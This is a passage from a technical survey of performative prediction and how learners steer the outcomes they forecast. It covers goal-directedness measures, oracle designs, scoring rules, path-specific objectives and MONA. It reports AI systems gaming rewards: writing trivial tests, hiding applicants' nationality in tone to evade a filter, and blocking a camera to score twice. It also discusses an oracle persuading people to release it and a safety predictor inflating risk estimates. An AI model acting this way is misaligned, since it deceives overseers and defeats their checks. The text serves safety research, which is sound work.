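*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that makes it even harder to distinguish a goal from a means. It measures a system's goal-directedness by how well the hypothesis that the system is pursuing a goal predicts its decisions. If a decision affects a later outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. This year's lending model affects losses several years from now through the borrowers it leaves behind, so a planner that pursues low losses in those later years is, by this measure, at least as goal-directed towards the state of the borrowers.

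### Solutions that a learner never finds

Premise 3 is about good optimisers, but an approximate optimiser may never find the steering solution. Suppose the congestion forecaster announces 50% plus a small amount δ today and forecasts accurately from then on. This raises today's expected error by δ² but lowers each later day's by δ², because the chance of congestion now alternates between slightly above and slightly below 50%.

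With a discount factor of 0.9, a forecaster that looks one day past today recovers 0.9δ², which is less than it loses. One that looks two days past today recovers 1.71δ². But losses and gains are both proportional to δ², so the gradient at δ = 0 is zero. A learner that follows the gradient from exactly 50% would never move, even with an unlimited horizon, although a slight random disturbance could start it moving.

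It would be unwise to rely on such failures. Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to optimise through its influence although nobody ran a gradient through the effects of its predictions:

- The model may search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to search.
- Another selection pressure may act on it, such as population-based training or economic competition.
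- A model trained only on historical data may generalise to a setting where its predictions affect the outcome.
- Developers may build powerful models by a process that doesn't use gradient updates at all.

Under the third possibility, the absence of steering during training does not show that a model won't steer later. A model that searches for predictions with low expected error cannot influence historical records, but it may be able to steer outcomes once people start acting on its predictions.

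A learner can also know about its influence without optimising over it, so evidence that a system understands its effect on people is not evidence that it steers them. For example, two forecasters may both know how the biased coin responds, but one announces the stable forecast because it will be correct, while the other announces the optimal one because it lowers the expected error.

### Measuring goal-directedness

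The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They imagine a range of decision-makers who pursue a given objective with different levels of competence, from choosing at random to choosing perfectly. For a single decision with n options, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(choice) − log(1/n)]

where π_β(choice) is the probability that an imagined decision-maker with competence β would make the system's actual choice. The score is therefore how much better the best of these decision-makers predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does.

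Suppose a bank repeatedly chooses between two models, one of which would make next year's borrowers easier to predict. If it picks that model 80% of the time, its MEG score for the goal of predictable borrowers is 0.19. The score is 0 if it chooses at random and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it always picks that model. A bank that always picked the other model would also score 0.69, because MEG doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it.

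The score is zero for anything the system can't affect, which rules out some false alarms. It also falls when a goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid with a cliff and found that enlarging the target area lowered the score of an optimal policy, because more policies would have succeeded. Similarly, if almost any lending model would make borrowers more predictable, a bank's choice of such a model is weak evidence that the bank was steering them.

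A high score does not show why a system behaves as it does. The predictive policing model eventually sends every patrol to one area, so assuming that it aims to concentrate patrols would predict its behaviour well, even though nobody selected the model for that effect. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its observed behaviour. One such intervention would be to change how long a learner's influence lasts.

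The method also requires running different policies in the environment. This is easy in a simulated grid, but a bank would have to try different lending models on real borrowers and wait for the results. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) recommends research that could lead to evaluating potentially dangerous models for goal-directedness, but describes its own work as preliminary and says reliable evaluations need much more research.

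*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Kenton and colleagues concede part of this, since what counts as a decision or a goal in their method depends on which variables the investigator includes. But an investigator can ask whether a learner's bias changes with how much its influence carries over, without settling whether the learner has a goal.

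Behaviour can also make a system look less goal-directed than it is, because the system may lack the ability to reach its goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore examined their language model's internal activity as well as its moves. They trained probes, small models that read information from a network's activations, and recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long. The activations contained more information about the layout and longer plans before the model reasoned in text, and more about the next move afterwards.

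Similar probes might show whether a recommender's network represents the future state of its users. If it does, that would be some evidence that the recommender forecasts its later effects and isn't just repeating a tactic that training favoured. The search would be harder than it was for Arghal and colleagues, who had given their model its goal in the prompt and knew what to look for.

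## Can a learner take account of its influence without steering?

Instead of searching a trained system for signs of steering, a designer can try to remove the reward for it. The learner could still use what it knows about its influence to make accurate predictions. For a forecast θ of an event that then happens with probability p, the expected squared error is again the sum of an error and an uncertainty:

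(θ − p)² + p(1 − p)

If the forecast affects p, the learner has to take account of its influence to reduce the error. It steers when it also chooses forecasts to reduce the uncertainty. Several designs are meant to keep the incentive to reduce the error while removing the incentive to reduce the uncertainty.

### Predictions that match their own results

One approach is to look for a self-consistent prediction, which matches the outcomes it brings about, without ranking candidates by their loss. In the model of Tsoy and colleagues with a feedback of 0.2, suppose an event has been happening 70% of the time but would naturally drift to 50%. A retrained model predicts 70%, and the event happens 62% of the time. A next-round optimiser predicts 63.3%, and the event happens 60.7% of the time, because the optimiser trades some accuracy for a more certain outcome. A forecaster that uses the same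 knowledge only to be accurate predicts 60%, and the event happens 60% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training such a forecaster with methods that leave out the influence term, such as repeated gradient descent. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson name the method after an instruction that stops the gradient from passing through the forecast's effect on the world.

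But there may be several self-consistent predictions. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecasts the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Under this formula, retraining leads to 10% from any forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any forecast above 60%. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the safe bank to the failing one. A forecaster that minimises performative risk would announce 100%, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and lowers the expected squared error to 0.054.

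Retraining doesn't select 90% because of its low loss, but the starting forecast still determines whether the bank is likely to fail, so whoever sets that forecast has power over the bank. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes point out that we would like the predictor to choose the outcome that is better for people, but then someone has to specify what "better" means, a problem that a pure predictor was supposed to avoid.

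They would prefer a predictor that ignores the consequences of its own prediction. One version forecasts what would happen if readers saw some fixed standard forecast instead of the predictor's own. For the bank, if the standard forecast is 50%, the predictor forecasts 47.6%. Once readers see that forecast, the true probability is 44.6%. The answer is unique and nearly right, but it depends on the standard. With a standard of 80%, the predictor would forecast 82.1%, and the true probability would be 84%.

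Rubi and Johannes doubt that training on historical records, which the model's predictions never affected, would reliably produce a predictor of this kind. Hiding the predictor's details from it may not be enough either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a predictor could make self-fulfilling predictions with only a rough model of itself, such as a belief that its predictions always seem to come true.

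### Scoring only what nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, prevent an oracle's prediction from affecting the outcome used to test it. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The paper assumes the worst case, in which some answer would persuade people to release the oracle from confinement and the oracle would receive the highest possible reward for getting out.

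With a small probability, their system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic scorer waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. If o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts and S is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads o, and a hidden o can't change F. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer. Manipulating readers earns nothing.

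Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people see a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. The oracle's error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not, because it predicts what the profit would be if nobody saw the prediction. The formula implies that the actual profit is always 30% higher than the published prediction. For the company in the example, a self-consistent forecaster would have predicted 10.5 and been right, but it would also have raised the profit by 75%.

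The protection fails if people respond to a hidden answer by asking another oracle the same question. The first oracle then has to predict a world that the second oracle's answer has influenced. Rubi and Johannes think this is likely, because people want answers and will rephrase their questions to get them. Two companies with separate oracles would have the same problem. Suppose investors can always see at least one of two profit forecasts and respond to it as before. Each oracle predicts the profit that would follow from the other's published forecast. If the first forecasts 6, the second forecasts 7.8, the first revises its forecast to 8.88, and they eventually converge on 10.5. Neither oracle is rewarded for influencing investors, but they still arrive at the self-consistent forecast, which includes its own full effect on profits.

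Hiding answers can also harm people. In Hudson's intensive-care example, an oracle trained on hidden answers would forecast the 90% death rate that patients face without extra care. When staff read a patient's forecast, they would provide that care, which cuts the rate to 20%. Patients whose forecasts stay hidden would go without it, and seven more of every ten would die than with the care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answers are hidden only in the model that the system uses for planning. This would spare real patients, but the forecasts would depend on how well that model represents a world without forecasts.

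Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe. This restricts how far the oracle can steer but doesn't remove the reward for steering. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where naming a possibility makes it likely, because the oracle would then be determining the outcome instead of describing it.

### Paying only for accuracy

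A designer can also keep the forecasts public and change how they are scored. Oesterheld and colleagues prove how far the best-scoring forecast can be from an accurate one. Let f(p) be the true probabilities after forecast p, and let L_f be the most that they move per unit change in the forecast. Let G(q) be the expected score of an accurate forecast when the true probabilities are q, with a slope of at most L_G and a curvature of at least γ. Then the best-scoring forecast p satisfies

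distance from p to f(p) ≤ L_f · L_G / γ

If L_f is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and the distance from p to it is at most this bound divided by 1 − L_f. The slope L_G limits how much the forecaster can gain by making the outcome more certain, and the curvature γ measures how heavily the score penalizes inaccuracy.

For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, with L_f at 0.2, this means the best-scoring forecast is at most 10 percentage points from the true probability, as found earlier, and at most 12.5 points from the self-consistent forecast. Both limits are reached if the response is linear and the self-consistent forecast is 87.5%. The best-scoring forecast is then 100%, and the event happens 90% of the time.

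The specially built scoring rules mentioned earlier can shrink these gaps for yes-or-no events, but they may be impractical. If L_f is 0.5 and the designer wants the forecast within 0.01 of the true probabilities, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalises a small misreport near 67% about 360 times as heavily as one near 50%. A model trained on it might learn to be accurate near 67% but not near 50%. When there are several self-consistent forecasts, such a rule also favours the lowest or the highest, which for the bank means 10% or 90%. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to the usual model and finds a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation in the extended model.

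Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove the reward for certainty more directly. They subtract the uncertainty p(1 − p) from the loss, so that only the error is left. The true p is unknown, but if the same forecast θ applies to n comparable cases and a share p̂ of them turn out to be yes, the error can be estimated as

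(p̂ − θ)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

If θ is 80% and seven of ten cases are yes, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.023 = −0.013. A single estimate can be negative, but on average the estimate equals the true squared error, even in small samples. A forecaster that minimises this error gains nothing by making outcomes more certain.

This requires at least two comparable outcomes for each forecast, so it can't score a forecast of a single unrepeatable event. It also can't choose between self-consistent forecasts, such as 10%, 60% and 90% in the bank example, because they all have an error of zero.

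### A forecast for each possible decision

In the intensive-care example, no single forecast is self-consistent, because any forecast high enough to trigger the extra care prevents most of the deaths. But a forecaster can correctly say that 90% of these patients will die without extra care and 20% with it. Boeken and colleagues call this a conditional forecast. If the forecast affects patients only through the decision to give care, both numbers stay correct whatever the forecast is. They prove that, if we know only which variables can affect which, a restriction of this kind is also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

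Conditional forecasts also stop retraining from alternating, as long as the records include comparable patients with and without the care. But they create a new way for a forecaster to improve its score with a false forecast. Suppose staff choose whichever option has the lower forecast death rate. With accurate forecasts, staff give the extra care, 20% of patients die and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster instead predicts that 95% will die with extra care, staff withhold it, 90% of patients die and the expected error is only 0.09. The false forecast goes undetected because no patient receives the extra care. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't in general prevent this kind of manipulation, even when a correct conditional forecast exists.

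One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster for good outcomes and add a smaller bonus for accuracy. In this example, the care raises survival by 70 percentage points. If each survivor is worth 1 and the accuracy bonus is at most 0.5, the forecaster can't gain by withholding care, because it would lose 0.7 on average and gain at most 0.5. The forecaster is then rewarded for steering towards survival. The remedy works only if the designer can state which outcomes are good and how much the options differ.

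Hudson makes forecasters compete, which avoids the need to specify good outcomes. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An easier outcome helps all of them equally, so the gain cancels. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster falsely predicts that 95% will die with care and another honestly predicts 20%, staff believe the lower figure and give the care. The liar's expected squared error is then 0.7225 and the honest forecaster's is 0.16, so the liar's score is −0.5625. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the option they would prefer if they knew the truth. Among rules that treat all outcomes, options and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can guarantee that.

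| Forecaster | Forecast death rate | Extra care? | Deaths | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 90% and 20% in turn | Every other round | 55% | 0.615 |
| Minimises performative risk | 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| Scored only on hidden forecasts | 90% | Yes, if staff read it | 20% | 0.65 |
| Conditional, alone | 90% without care, 95% with | No | 90% | 0.09 |
| Conditional, competing | 90% without care, 20% with | Yes | 20% | 0.16 |

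Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight options and eight outcomes. A neural network supplied the true probabilities, and the gradient passed through each prediction's effect on the decision. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the chosen options but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising. Competition between two different predictions from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, faster than training without the gradient through the decision did.

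The main theorem assumes that all forecasters have the same information, which separate companies' models would not. The options must also be specific enough that the forecaster can't influence what they leave open. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose but not which dish, so a forecaster can still influence the meal. If it predicts that the professor won't enjoy the meal, the professor orders a cheaper dish. A public traffic forecast is harder to handle because thousands of drivers respond to it and no single decision-maker can follow the required rule.

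The same issue affects proposals to use predictors as safeguards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be to estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action will cause harm, so that the action can be blocked if the risk is too high. If training scored these estimates only for actions that went ahead, the predictor could improve its score by overstating the risk of hard-to-predict actions, because those actions would be blocked and the estimates never scored. Whether such a safeguard steers therefore depends on how its training handles blocked actions.

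### Blocking some routes to the reward

The previous designs deal with rewards for accuracy. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) considers any reward that a learner could raise by changing something it shouldn't. The paper calls part of the world delicate if that part is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. People's political beliefs may be an example.

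Their method calculates each action's reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. The reward still includes the action's other effects. In the causal diagrams described earlier, this cuts every path that runs from the action through the delicate part to the reward, so the learner has no incentive to control that part. Unlike a penalty on preference shifts, the method doesn't reward the learner for keeping anything the same.

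In the first test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent trained with the person's position as the delicate part takes the long way, because its objective calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so it has no incentive to push them. But if it sometimes acts at random and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short way and gets the larger reward.

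They also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as the delicate part. Interests changed less than under population-based training alone, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' interests still changed, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

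The designer has to choose the right routes to block. In the earlier example, outcomes have mean 1 + 0.2θ and variance 1 − 0.4θ. If the designer blocks the effect on the variance, the best prediction is 1.25, which is accurate, and the learner doesn't steer. If the designer instead blocks the effect on the mean, with 1.25 as the default, the best prediction is 1.45 because the learner still biases its predictions to reduce the noise.

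Experiments also can't generally measure these path-specific effects over more than one step, because that requires knowing how people would have developed if the learner had acted differently while everything else responded to its real action. So a designer needs a simulator or strong assumptions to estimate them. The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider stability hard to prove.

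### Borrowed foresight

A planner gets its foresight from the value of later states. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace that value with an overseer's judgement. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The learner maximises

immediate reward + approval

for the current step only. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, and it must not depend on what actually happens. In the Bellman equation for populations with memory, this would replace the value of the next population, κV(d′), with an estimate from someone outside the learner. The learner can still take actions that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

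Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

- The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Under MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.
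- The same model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an identical Welsh applicant's. Under MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
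- An agent in a small grid could earn 1 by pushing a box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. With a horizon of one step, it didn't.

The method failed in the loan experiment when the researchers replaced the approval with the result of passing the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model. The learner again hid nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. Approval has to reflect whether an action looks sensible to the overseer, not whether it worked.

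MONA also doesn't prevent a learner from steering within a single step. A forecaster trained this way could still bias its forecast as a next-round optimiser does, and a chatbot could still flatter a user for a thumbs-up. The learner also has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that a model may pursue goals that its training doesn't reward, which is a limit of any method that only changes incentives.

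The overseer's foresight also limits the learner's performance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 from the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They thought this loss of performance was too great for the systems of early 2025 and proposed the method for much more capable ones.

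### When a forecast should change the outcome

Removing the reward for steering can also remove useful influence. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of a collision. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted collision doesn't happen.

Suppose a driver has a 40% chance of crashing without a warning and brakes in proportion to the forecast p, so that the chance becomes 0.4(1 − p). The designs would then produce different warnings:

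| Forecaster | Forecast | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Minimises performative risk | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Scored only on hidden forecasts | 40% | 24% |
| Always gives the strongest warning | 100% | 0% |

The self-consistent forecast is the only accurate one, but it prevents the fewest crashes. Steering happens to prevent more, because the outcome is easier to predict when fewer drivers crash. The hidden-forecast design prevents more still, because it tells drivers what would happen if nobody warned them. The strongest warning prevents every crash in this simple model, although real drivers would soon ignore a constant alarm. A designer who wants fewer crashes therefore needs to specify that aim and its drawbacks separately, because no measure of accuracy includes them.

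Fybish and Susnjak cite Khosrowi's argument that designers should neither simply welcome influence nor always counteract it. Welcoming it may let their values shape the model in ways that damage its credibility, while always counteracting it may lose its benefits.
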